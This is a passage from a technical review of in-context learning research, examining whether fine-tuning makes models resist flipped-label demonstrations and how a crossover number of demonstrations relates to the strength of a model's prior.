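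### State-space and hybrid models

If attention causes a ceiling, as Gao and Gao's measurements suggested, state-space models such as Mamba might not have it, because they don't use attention. But they process text in order and compress it into a fixed-size state, which might cause another limit. Hybrid models combine attention with state-space layers.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* compares three transformers, two state-space models and two hybrids, all pretrained and with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. All seven did better with 4 to 32 flipped demonstrations than with none, and the gains generally grew as demonstrations were added. The models that relied on attention improved most.

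In the same study, performance mostly stopped improving after eight demonstrations when labels were partly random, but the models kept learning beyond that point when labels were consistently flipped. One possible explanation is that models need only a few ordinary demonstrations to identify a familiar task, but have more to learn when the pairing of inputs and labels is unfamiliar. If so, a plateau at eight demonstrations with ordinary labels is weak evidence of where the curve for flipped labels will flatten.

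These gains don't necessarily mean that the demonstrations overrode the prior. On a two-label task, a model that went from 10% to 40% would gain 30 points but still follow its prior most of the time.

### Thousands of demonstrations with ordinary labels

The LLaMA-2 curves from Kossen and colleagues ended when the model's 4,096-token window was full. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) show how far accuracy can rise beyond that length. They tested the original Llama-2-7B and a version trained further to read up to 80,000 tokens, both on ordinary labels. The table gives the best accuracy of each.

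| Data set | Labels | Original model | Extended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9% | 87.5% |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4% | 88.1% |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9% | 89.3% |

On all four data sets, the original model did best at its longest prompt, so its accuracy had apparently not leveled off when it reached its context limit. The further training may account for part of the difference, but the extended model also improved with longer prompts. Across five data sets, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised its accuracy by an average of 36.8 points, and on some data sets accuracy was still rising past 2,000.

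The reason for these gains limits what we can infer from them about overrides. With 151 labels, ten demonstrations can't show every label. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that longer prompts help mainly because they are more likely to contain examples that resemble the query. They tested this by letting each demonstration attend only to nearby ones while the query could attend to all of them, and accuracy stayed nearly as high. By contrast, two demonstrations are enough to show the whole rule in a two-label flip. More reviews similar to the query might help the model copy flipped labels, but they wouldn't necessarily teach it to reverse its answers.

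The order of the demonstrations also affects accuracy in long prompts. With 1,169 demonstrations from Clinic-150, placing all the examples of each label together lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. Grouping them this way made little difference in short prompts. An experimenter who listed all the "positive" demonstrations before the "negative" ones could therefore produce an apparent ceiling at large numbers of demonstrations.

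### Curves that flatten or fall

More demonstrations don't always help. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) swapped the "Yes" and "No" answers in Navigate, a task that asks whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the starting point. Gemma-2 27B did very badly from demonstrations alone, and much better when fine-tuned on the flipped task. The study used up to 100 demonstrations on BIG-Bench Hard, the collection of reasoning tasks that includes Navigate, so this failure probably extends well beyond the few-shot range.

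The plateau may not be specific to flipped labels, however. The model's average accuracy over 23 tasks from the collection also stopped rising with ordinary labels, which agree with the prior. It was 64.6% when 30 examples were available and 64.2% when about 150 were.

Flipped labels are also hard to detect in Navigate, because the model has to solve each walk before it can tell that the label is wrong. Suppose it is 90% confident about each walk and right 90% of the time. Each flipped demonstration then adds an average of 1.76 to the log-odds of the flipped task. If it is 65% confident and right 65% of the time, the average falls to 0.19, because about a third of the flipped labels look correct to it. At 65%, it would need roughly nine times as many demonstrations to overcome the same prior, and it would score only 65% even if it overrode the prior completely.

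Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a plateau with much longer prompts in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ordinary demonstrations from Banking77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Accuracy rose and then flattened at about 50 to 70 demonstrations per category, or 3,850 to 5,390 in total. But 5,390 demonstrations fill the model's 128,000-token window, so the plateau is at the very end of the range they could measure. Accuracy was 80.8% with 3,850 demonstrations and 82.3% with 5,390, while reshuffling the demonstrations changed it by 2 to 3 points, so slow growth would look much the same as a plateau.

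Upasani and colleagues have stronger evidence that more demonstrations can do harm. When they chose the examples in each category that most resembled the query, accuracy fell from 83.4% with 77 demonstrations to 67.4% with 5,390. Accuracy was 82.3% with 5,390 randomly chosen demonstrations, so prompt length can't be the only cause. They attribute the drop to redundancy among the examples.

They also found that the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct got worse on the longest Banking77 prompts. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, its accuracy rose from 48.0% with no demonstrations to 51.9% with four, then fell to 48.8% with 32. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so that fall could be noise. The drop on Banking77 is stronger evidence against assuming that a larger model can always make use of a longer prompt.

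Arora and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they filled whole context windows with demonstrations. Many models degraded near the end of the window, so the researchers fitted their law only to the first 90% of it. This was sensible because their law can only describe a curve that rises or stays level. But if degradation begins gradually, it could start before the 90% cutoff, cancel out the benefit of further demonstrations, and produce a flat stretch in the remaining data.

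Degradation can also distort a comparison between base and tuned models. In the Llama 3.1 8B pair, the base model degraded, so the Instruct version could seem easier to override at the longest prompts simply because it degraded less with length.

### Telling a ceiling from slow growth

The most informative measurement would be the log-odds of the flipped label against the ordinary one, taken as the prompt length doubles repeatedly until the window is nearly full. Kossen and colleagues fitted 140 demonstrations from SST-2, whose texts are short, into 4,096 tokens, so a 128,000-token window should hold nearly 4,000 even with a tenth of it unused.

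If the log-odds keep rising by a similar or growing amount with each doubling of the number of demonstrations, the curve is rising slowly but hasn't leveled off. If they stay flat and below zero over several doublings, adding more demonstrations probably no longer helps. A flat curve above zero would mean the model had switched its answers but was still not certain of them, which is closer to what Kossen and colleagues found in their largest model.

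A finite experiment can show that a curve is rising too slowly to matter, even though it can't prove that the curve will never rise again. Suppose the log-odds are still 2 below the crossover and rise by only 0.1 each time the number of demonstrations doubles. Reaching the crossover would take 20 more doublings, or about a million times as many demonstrations, which no prompt could hold.

Experimenters should also run the same prompts with ordinary and arbitrary labels, in addition to flipped ones. If all three curves flatten or fall at the same length, the likely cause is the length of the prompt or a missing skill. If only the flipped curve stays low, the prior is the better explanation. Adding irrelevant text while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed would show how much length alone hurts performance.

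None of these studies has done all this with both a base model and its tuned version, which is necessary to find out what fine-tuning contributes. Kossen and colleagues tested matched Falcon models on flipped labels, but their prompts held at most 67 demonstrations on the tasks where the comparison was informative. Arora and colleagues compared matched Llama models over long prompts, but on personas, refusals and ordinary benchmarks. The task probabilities levelled off near their maximum in both models. However, they came from the fitted law, which forces them towards 1 whenever the demonstrated task predicts the examples better than its rival. The raw learning curves are better evidence, but they don't include a label flip.

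Upasani and colleagues ran both versions of Llama 3.1 8B with thousands of demonstrations, again with ordinary labels. Between 3,850 and 5,390 demonstrations, the base model rose from 33.9% to 35.9%, and the Instruct version from 80.8% to 82.3%. The base model's scores look suspiciously low, given that the older Llama-2-7B, in its extended form, reached 88.1% on the same task. In the Llama-2 test, however, Bertsch and colleagues allowed their models to produce only valid labels. If the base Llama 3.1 was losing points to badly formatted answers, then most of the gap between the two versions has little to do with learning from demonstrations, and a flipped-label test would have to fix the formatting problem first.

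## Whether the kind of fine-tuning decides the outcome

Even complete learning curves for a base model and its tuned version would show only the effect of one training recipe on one model, and another recipe might have a different effect. Flan-PaLM resisted flipped labels, while text-davinci-002, another instruction-tuned model, reversed most of its answers. These models differ in both pretraining and tuning, so the contrast can't show which mattered. But it raises the possibility that resistance to demonstrations comes from what a model learns from particular tuning data rather than from fine-tuning in general.

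In the Llama models, chat tuning seems to have mattered less than size. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested base and chat models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters on five classification tasks, using 1,000 test prompts per data set and five random seeds. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations. The researchers flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels and scored answers against the true labels. In both the base and chat models, the larger models lost more accuracy as more labels were flipped, while the small models stayed roughly level and seldom fell below chance. Shi and colleagues describe this effect as similar or even stronger in the base models, which would fit chat tuning modestly weakening it, but they report the accuracies only as plotted curves, so the size of any difference is hard to judge.

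Their theory doesn't explain why the small models resist flipped labels. It treats those labels as noise, which larger models pick up because they use more features of the input. But in their regression model the prediction is proportional to the demonstrated labels, so flipping every label reverses the prediction whatever the model's size. That model has no built-in preference for ordinary labels that demonstrations would have to override.

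### Training on labels that mean nothing

Symbol tuning is a better test, because it holds the model fixed and changes what the tuning data reward. Wei and colleagues started from Flan-PaLM and trained it further on prompts that it could not answer without reading the demonstrations. They built each training prompt as follows:

1. Choose one of 22 public classification data sets.
2. Leave out any instruction that describes the task, and pick a random layout for the inputs and labels.
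3. Replace each label with one drawn at random from about 30,000 integers, strings of characters and words.
4. Include 2 to 10 demonstrations per class, then a new input whose replacement label the model must predict.

"Foo" might label enjoyable films in one prompt and factual questions in the next, so the model has to infer the label's meaning each time.

The extra training was short compared with the earlier instruction tuning, which ran for 21,000 to 60,000 steps. The models with 8 and 62 billion parameters had 4,000 extra steps, and the 540-billion-parameter model had 1,000. Wei and colleagues then flipped the labels of six two-label data sets that neither round of tuning had used. Each prompt held four demonstrations per class, and a model that fully followed the flipped labels would score near 100%. As a control, they gave other copies of Flan-PaLM the same number of extra steps on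 ordinary instruction data.

| Accuracy on flipped labels | Flan-PaLM | After more instruction tuning | After symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 26.5% | 26.3% | 53.0% |
| 62B | 23.8% | 24.2% | 57.5% |
| 62B, longer pretraining | 27.3% | 26.5% | 62.3% |
| 540B | 20.7% | 19.2% | 54.7% |

More training on ordinary data had almost no effect on accuracy with flipped labels. Symbol tuning raised it by 27 to 36 points, although its training prompts contained no flipped labels. On average, the symbol-tuned models followed flipped labels at least as well as PaLM had before any instruction tuning. This is strong evidence that Flan-PaLM's resistance came from what the model learned from its tuning data.

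The symbol-tuning result is weaker evidence of an override. Average scores of 53% to 62% are not far above guessing, so for most data sets symbol tuning removed the advantage of the ordinary labels without giving the flipped ones a clear lead. On three of the six data sets, some symbol-tuned models did much better than guessing. All the prompts held eight demonstrations, so the results can't show whether more demonstrations would have completed the switch to the flipped labels.

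The results with arbitrary labels help show whether the gain came from better reading of pairings or from weaker reliance on word meaning. With no instruction in the prompt, Flan-PaLM-540B scored 58.1% on arbitrary labels before symbol tuning, against 42.4% for guessing. Symbol tuning added only 5.5 points to that score, compared with 34 points on flipped labels. The tasks were not all the same, but most of the gain in that model probably came from weaker reliance on word meaning. Flan-PaLM-8B scored only 44.2% on arbitrary labels before symbol tuning, so it may have had to learn to read the pairings as well.

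The smallest model also seems to have lost some prior knowledge. Its accuracy with ordinary labels fell by 6 to 7 points, whereas the larger models improved by 1 to 4 points. The larger models evidently retained the meaning of "positive" and could use it when the demonstrations agreed with that meaning.

The choice of replacement labels mattered a good deal, and words worked best for every model size. The 8-billion-parameter model reached 33.3% on flipped labels when trained only on integers and 34.3% when trained only on strings of characters. Practice at reading pairings therefore doesn't transfer fully to labels with a contrary meaning, and the model seems to need practice with real words that don't carry their usual sense.

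Wei and colleagues also mixed symbol-tuning data with ordinary instruction data. About 16% symbol data was enough to considerably improve performance on arbitrary labels, and larger shares added little. Accuracy on flipped labels, however, kept rising as the share grew. The ordinary examples probably kept rewarding the models for relying on word meaning. A developer who adds a small amount of symbol tuning to a standard recipe may therefore get a model that learns new labels well but still tends not to follow flipped ones.

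### Putting demonstrations in the training prompts

Unlike most instruction tuning, symbol tuning uses arbitrary labels and fills the training prompts with demonstrations. The demonstrations alone don't seem to be enough to make a model follow the labels in its prompt, since MetaICL was also trained on prompts full of demonstrations and wrong labels still had almost no effect on it.

*You Only Fine-tune Once* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extended the MetaICL approach to long prompts. Its training prompts hold between about 20 and 1,500 examples, depending on the length of the texts, and the model learns from its error on every answer in the prompt. The first answer trains it to work without demonstrations, the next few train it on short prompts, and the later ones train it on long prompts. This takes much less computation than building a separate training prompt for each length. In tests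 of models with around 7 billion parameters, on data sets they had not trained on, the method beat tuning on short prompts by 1.3 points on classification, 3.1 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 4.2 on tasks with several labels per item.

These are ordinary benchmark tasks, so the gains show that training can improve the use of long prompts when the demonstrations agree with the prior. It is doubtful that the same training would help a model follow flipped labels, given the MetaICL results. An obvious experiment would combine the two methods, with hundreds of demonstrations per training prompt and arbitrary words as labels.

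Bornschein and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task at a time, with demonstrations in the training prompts. With about 150 examples of each BIG-Bench Hard task, Gemma-2 27B averaged 81.8% when it had demonstrations in both training and testing, and 72.6% when it had them in neither. The combined method did especially well on a version of Navigate with "Yes" and "No" swapped, but the researchers had tuned the model on that version, so the demonstrations agreed with the fine-tuning. An override test would give that tuned model demonstrations with the ordinary labels and check whether it returned to using them. The linear-attention theory suggests that this model might be less likely to switch back than one tuned without demonstrations, because all the demonstrations in its training matched one task.

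With fewer than ten examples of the swapped task, plain fine-tuning misleadingly appeared to beat both methods that used demonstrations. Its scores were nearer to 50% because the model was closer to guessing, while with the other methods it was working out the walks and then giving the ordinary answer. A model that solves 80% of the walks but doesn't account for the swap scores 20%. A low score on a flipped task can therefore mean that the model has the skill but is applying the wrong convention, which is much easier to fix than a missing skill. Here, stating in both training and testing that all the answers were flipped raised accuracy considerably.

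### Tasks whose answers only the examples can supply

Flipping labels is an artificial way to make a model depend on its prompt. Predicting a particular person's survey answers is a more natural one, because only that person's earlier answers reveal their opinions. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 90 such tasks in *Spectrum Tuning*, including individual opinions, preferences between chatbot replies and draws from unknown number distributions. They use the term "in-context steerability" for a model's ability to adapt to the examples in its prompt, and distinguish this from using examples to bring out knowledge the model already has.

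They measure it by the loss on the k-th example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that example's answer after reading a description of the task and all the earlier examples:

loss on example k = −log P(answer k | description, earlier examples)

They average this over k, the number of earlier examples, which ranges from one to as many as fit in a 1,024-token prompt. For multiple-choice tasks, they also record how often the model's top answer is correct. They compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and use the best result from three prompt formats for each tuned model.

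Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. The effect on loss was more one-sided but varied by model family. Tuned Gemma and Qwen had higher loss on all 50 of their multiple-choice comparisons, while tuned Llama was worse on 11, level on 11 and better on 3. On a separate set of general capability tests, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so it did not make the models worse at everything that involves examples.

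Loss and accuracy can look different, as in the figures for the World Values Survey, which use up to 21 earlier answers from the same person.

| Predicting one person's survey answers | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, loss | 1.50 | 4.10 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-3-12B, accuracy | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, loss | 1.74 | 4.35 | 1.48 |
| Qwen3-14B, accuracy | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
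| Llama-3.1-8B, loss | 1.57 | 1.76 | 1.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |

A loss of 1.50 corresponds to a geometric average probability of 22% for the person's actual answer, and a loss of 4.10 to 1.7%. Yet Gemma's accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so the tuned model was far too confident in its wrong answers but not wrong much more often. Either a much stronger prior or general overconfidence could explain this, and a loss averaged over k can't distinguish them. Separate losses for each k would be more informative, because the harm from a strong prior should be greatest at small k and fade as examples accumulate.

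Sorensen and colleagues' own training method shows that fine-tuning need not have this drawback. They start from the base model, give it a task description followed by examples in random order, and train it only on the answers. In a fifth of cases they drop the description, so the examples are the only guide. On tasks from sources not used in training, the resulting models had lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Their accuracy was tied in 10, better in 3 and worse in 2. On free text, they matched the base models in 28 of 33 comparisons, did better in 4 and did worse in 1.

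In most cases, Spectrum Tuning keeps a base model's steerability and improves its calibration. It is never applied to an instruction-tuned model, so it doesn't repair one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that ordinary instruction tuning may create priors too strong for demonstrations to override, but they offer this as one of three hypotheses and leave it to later work. Their prompts were also too short to settle the question.

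### When memory makes the prompt unnecessary

The effect of tuning can change direction during a single run. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) gave models passages that contradicted facts from pretraining and measured the share of answers that followed the passage. As Llama2-7B was instruction-tuned on the TULU data set, this share rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%, while its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The same rise and fall occurred in Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, and with two other tuning sets. It also occurred when the prompt asked for a famous saying with the wrong last word. That task is closer to a label flip because it asks for an unusual output without asserting anything false.

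Goyal and colleagues attribute the late decline to a change in which examples drive training. Early on, the model does worst on questions it can't answer without the passage, so those questions have the most influence on its weights, and it learns to use passages. Once it handles them well, most of the remaining error comes from questions where the passage repeats something the model already knows, and it can reduce that error by relying more on memory. The late decline still appeared when they removed the training examples that had no passage.

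Ordinary demonstrations are similarly redundant, since a model that knows what "positive" means can label a review without them. If the explanation carries over, tuning on such demonstrations should at first strengthen the model's use of input-label pairings and later weaken it. Two models tuned on identical data could then differ in how easily demonstrations override their priors, only because one trained longer. Goyal and colleagues didn't test label pairings, but an experimenter could check this prediction by running a flipped-label test on checkpoints saved throughout tuning.

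*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* varies the training data directly and gets a result that fits. Models trained with supporting passages in their prompts attended more to passages in later tests, and relied less on stored knowledge, than models trained without them.

Some of the apparent loss depends on the prompt format. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether eight open models could find a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text. Most did worse after instruction tuning, but much of the loss disappeared when the researchers removed the markers that divide a chat into user and assistant turns. Llama-2-13B-Chat recovered 92.1% of the key words with the markers and 95.8% without them. The markers also reduced the models' attention to the user's text. Finding a sentence is much easier than learning a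 reversed rule, but the result shows that a tuned model can keep an ability and use it less in the format it was tuned on.

### False statements and common words

Researchers also use "prior" for a model's beliefs about facts and for its tendency to produce common words. Tuning has moved these in different directions, but neither is a task prior.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) found that three small models became much more resistant to false statements after instruction tuning. They either stated a false fact in one short sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", or elaborated it in a longer, coherent passage, and measured how often the model's answer followed the false claim.

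| Answers that follow the false claim | Short statement, base → tuned | Coherent passage, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Given the results in the right-hand column, tuning is unlikely to have destroyed the models' ability to follow the prompt. The tuned models seem to have learned to rely less on an unsupported assertion that contradicts their stored knowledge, which is sensible when the assertion is false. Measurements inside the models support this. Largely the same attention heads controlled whether the models used the prompt or memory before and after tuning, and suppressing the heads that favoured the prompt reduced reliance on it in both versions.

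But the passages contain more evidence than the short statements, as well as better evidence, because they tend to repeat the false claim and add supporting details. Repeating the short statement several times would show whether the tuned models needed better evidence or just more of it.

A long, consistent set of flipped demonstrations should overcome a model's scepticism about the labels, but it wouldn't help a model that can't apply the flipped rule. If a model assigns each label a one-in-ten chance of being a mistake, a single flipped label can easily be explained as a mistake, but the chance of eight independent mistakes in a row is one in a hundred million.

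Instruction tuning doesn't always increase this scepticism. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models generally accepted a belief in the prompt that contradicted their knowledge at least as often as their tuned versions did. However, the tuned version of Qwen3-8B agreed with the stated belief 18.1% more often on average than the base model.

The word-frequency prior moved the other way. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that a model's prediction can be split into a part that favours common words and a part that depends on the context:

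P(word | context) ∝ (frequency of the word)^λ × (support from the context)

The exponent λ measures how much the model relies on raw frequency. If one word is 100 times as common as another, frequency alone favours it by a factor of 10 when λ is 0.5, and by about 2.5 when λ is 0.2. Liu and colleagues measured λ on encyclopedia text in 13 models that had been further trained for reasoning or mathematics. In 12 of them, λ was significantly closer to zero than in the corresponding base model. They suggest that reasoning requires a model to draw more on its context.

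λ can't show whether these models also follow flipped labels more readily, because the frequency term is the same whatever review the model is labelling. If "positive" and "negative" are equally common, the term cancels out when they are compared, and if one is more common, the term favours it for good and bad reviews alike. A preference for calling bad reviews "negative" therefore has to come from the other part of the formula. The result shows that post-training can weaken one kind of prior, but not what it does to the prior over tasks.

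### Reinforcement learning with a known prior

An experiment with very small models comes closest to showing why post-training can push either way. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained models from scratch on nine million simple puzzle games, so they knew the prior exactly. In a typical game, a key opens a chest four times in five. Occasionally the rule has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer. Each time the key fails, the odds that the rule has changed rise fivefold.

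For a rule that changes in 5% of games, the pretrained models switched to the hammer at a rate that about matched the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the rule had changed. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for solving the puzzle. Switching is the better choice once the probability of a change passes about 44%.

| Failures of the key | Probability that the rule has changed | Model chooses the hammer before reinforcement learning | After |
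|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

The same training made the models more likely to keep their prior after one failure and more likely to abandon it after two. When the rule was less reliable, changing in 30% of games, training raised the rate of switching after a single failure from 67% to 84%. In each case, the models moved towards the choice that earned more reward.

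Learning to switch from the key to the hammer depended on the models already trying the hammer often enough. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made the right switch rarer in the pretraining games. When it appeared in at most 1 in 232 of the decisions made after two failures, none of 90 training runs learned to switch. The key still worked most of the time and earned rewards, so training reduced the already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training at the 1-in-232 level, however, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, because the models had more chances to try the hammer and succeed.

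If language models behave like the puzzle models, reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks would make flipped answers rarer, since they are almost never rewarded there. Training on prompts where following an unusual pairing is often rewarded should make them more common, as symbol tuning did by another method. However, the puzzle models learned from their own failed attempts, which may not work like demonstrations written by someone else. A direct test would train copies of one base model on prompts that flip the labels in different known proportions, then compare their learning curves on new flipped tasks.

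## Whether the number of demonstrations needed measures entrenchment

The crossover number, N*, is the number of demonstrations at which the demonstrated task becomes as probable as the one the prior favours. It is easier to report than whole learning curves when comparing many tuned models. Entrenchment here means the strength of the tuned prior, measured by the log-odds against the demonstrated task before any demonstrations. N* depends on that prior, but also on how much the model learns from each demonstration. So if a base model crosses over after 10 flipped demonstrations and its tuned version after 40, it doesn't follow that fine-tuning made the ordinary task four times as entrenched.

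### From log-odds to a crossover number

Bigelow and colleagues derive N* from their log-odds model, including its steering term:

log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

As before, b is the prior log-odds (negative when the prior favours the other task), am is the effect of steering with strength m, γ sets the strength of the evidence from N demonstrations, and α sets how much that evidence is discounted.

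The two tasks are equally probable when the log-odds are zero, so γN^(1−α) must equal −(am + b). Solving for N gives the crossover number:

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This works only if am + b is negative, γ is positive and α is below 1. If am + b is positive, the model favours the demonstrated task before any demonstrations, so there is no crossover point. Without steering, the am term disappears, so a model with b = −3, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 has N* = 3² = 9.

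To measure entrenchment with N*, we have to assume that fine-tuning changes b, much as steering changes am, and leaves γ and α unchanged. A higher N* would then always mean a stronger prior.

### The evidence from steering

Steering lets an experimenter shift the prior in chosen steps and check whether N* changes with it. Bigelow and colleagues collected data at 29 steering strengths. They fitted their model with up to three neighbouring strengths left out at a time, then predicted the crossovers at the omitted strengths. Predicted and observed crossovers correlated at 0.97 in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, and at 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

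This supports the measure because a, b, γ and α stayed the same at every steering strength, and only m varied. If steering had also changed how much the models learned from each demonstration, these predictions would probably have been much worse.

The test was easier to pass than the correlation of 0.97 suggests. The fit usually included strengths on both sides of those left out, so most of the predictions were interpolations. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so the predictions could all have been too low or too high. The experimenters chose m but estimated a from the learning curves, so they had no separate measurement of how far the prior had moved.

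Steering is also only an analogy for fine-tuning. The best reason to take the analogy seriously comes from *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It compared steering vectors with two kinds of weight update, LoRA and direct tuning of a single weight matrix, in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, at the same layers that Bigelow and colleagues had steered. Xu, Wu and colleagues multiplied each finished update by a range of factors and measured the log-odds between an answer that expressed a target trait and one that expressed its opposite. With all three methods, the log-odds changed roughly in proportion to the factor for small factors and levelled off for large ones.

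But scaling up a finished update isn't the same as training for longer, which can change the direction of the update as well as its size. There is also a difference in what each method does to the model's activations:

- Steering adds m × Δb, a fixed vector that is the same whatever the model is reading.
- A weight update adds m × ΔW × h, where h is the input to the layer, so its effect depends on the text.

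A prompt with 50 flipped demonstrations gives a different h from a prompt with none. A weight update could therefore shift the log-odds by different amounts at different prompt lengths, which would change γ or α in the formula as well as b. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues measured answers to individual queries, so we can't tell from them whether this happens.

### Why N* is not proportional to entrenchment

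Even if fine-tuning changed only the prior, N* would be a misleading scale for entrenchment. When evidence is steady (α = 0), N* is proportional to the logarithm of the odds. At a likelihood ratio of 4 per demonstration, it takes 3.3 demonstrations to overcome odds of 99 to 1, and only twice as many, 6.6, to overcome odds 99 times as long (9,801 to 1).

When later demonstrations count for less, N* grows faster than the log-odds. This table uses γ = 1.

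| Prior log-odds | Odds against the demonstrated task | N* at α = 0 | N* at α = 0.5 | N* at α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 20 to 1 | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| −6 | 403 to 1 | 6 | 36 | 1,296 |
| −9 | 8,103 to 1 | 9 | 81 | 6,561 |

At α = 0.5, doubling the prior log-odds from −3 to −6 raises N* from 9 to 36. In the opening example, the rise from 10 to 40 demonstrations would therefore mean the prior log-odds had doubled, not quadrupled.

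This makes it hard to work out how much of N* is due to fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the log-odds by 3 in two different models, again with α = 0.5. If the first model started at −3, its N* rises by 27. If the second started at −6, its N* rises by 45, so the same shift looks larger in the model that already had the stronger prior. The ratio of N* after fine-tuning to N* before is also inconsistent, at 4 for the first model and 2.25 for the second. The difference in b before and after fine-tuning is 3 for both.

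Discounting also magnifies errors in estimates of b/γ. An estimate that is 10% too high makes N* 21% too high at α = 0.5 and 46% too high at α = 0.75.

Converting N* back into log-odds, using −b = γ(N*)^(1−α), removes the distortion but requires γ and α. Fitting those to a learning curve also gives b, which can then be reported directly as the measure of the prior. N* is still useful for deciding how long a prompt needs to be.

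### When the same N* has different causes

A more serious problem is that N* depends on the strength of the prior relative to the evidence from each demonstration. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 against the flipped task and each demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 4, so N* is 3.3. If fine-tuning leaves the prior alone but cuts the likelihood ratio to 1.5, N* rises to 11.3. It also rises to 11.3 if the ratio stays at 4 and fine-tuning raises the odds against the flipped task to about 6.7 million to 1.

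The table shows the probability of the flipped label in each case. When the likelihood ratio is 4, that label has a probability of 0.8 under the flipped task and 0.2 under the ordinary task. When the ratio is 1.5, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

| Demonstrations | Before tuning | Tuning weakens the evidence | Tuning strengthens the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
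| 8 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Both tuned models pass 0.5 between 11 and 12 demonstrations, but they can be told apart by the slope and ceiling of their learning curves. With weaker evidence, the curve rises slowly to a ceiling of 0.60. With a stronger prior, it barely moves for eight demonstrations and then rises quickly to 0.80. The starting point alone would be misleading, because the model with weaker evidence starts higher, at 0.40, even though tuning left its prior against the flipped task unchanged. It starts higher because its two tasks now give similar answers.

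Bigelow and colleagues found this ambiguity in their own data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needed more demonstrations to cross over on narcissism than on the other personas, which might suggest a stronger prior against it. But small amounts of steering also had less effect on narcissism, and they suggest that the data set may carry a weaker signal of the persona. The larger Llama-3.1-70B adopted personas after only a few demonstrations. A weaker prior or faster learning could explain this, and N* doesn't distinguish between them.

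There is good reason to think fine-tuning changes the rate of learning too. In the scaling law from Arora and colleagues, the crossover number is

N* = log(ρ₋/ρ₊) / [K × log(P₊/P₋)]

The drop in K that they found for Machiavellianism would by itself have made N* 2.4 times as high in the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B as in the base model, even if the prior were the same. The rise in P₊ had the opposite effect. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that fine-tuning a model specifically to resist demonstrations of unwanted behaviour flattened its learning curve.

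The effect on learning may even reverse as training continues. *New News* (2025) fine-tuned models on news items and tracked how well they answered questions about them. In most runs, the models got worse at using an item placed in the prompt as they got better at answering without it, and longer training often restored the lost ability. The news in the prompt agreed with the fine-tuning, so it was not overriding a prior. But if learning from flipped demonstrations follows the same pattern, N* could rise and then fall during training even as the prior kept getting stronger.

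### What else moves the crossover

N* counts demonstrations, but some demonstrations are more informative than others. In the artificial-sequence experiments, longer examples made learning more efficient, which would lower N* even if the prior stayed the same. Repetition also matters, though not always in the expected direction. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that redundant documents changed models' answers more often than varied ones did. With only one or two documents, however, Llama-3.1-70B needed distinct evidence before it began to change its answers.

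The order of the demonstrations can change how much each one affects the model's answer. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) distinguishes the share of demonstrations that an experimenter has altered from the share of the evidence they supply. The two are equal only if the model gives every demonstration the same weight. Suppose 2 of 10 demonstrations carry the wrong label, and the model gives each of the last two a fifth of the total weight and divides the rest equally among the other eight. The wrong labels then supply 40% of the evidence if they come last and 15% if they come earlier. Liu suggests ending a prompt with one correctly labelled demonstration of a different class, to protect against a run of identical labels. If the placement of a single example can have that much effect, N* needs to be averaged over many orders.

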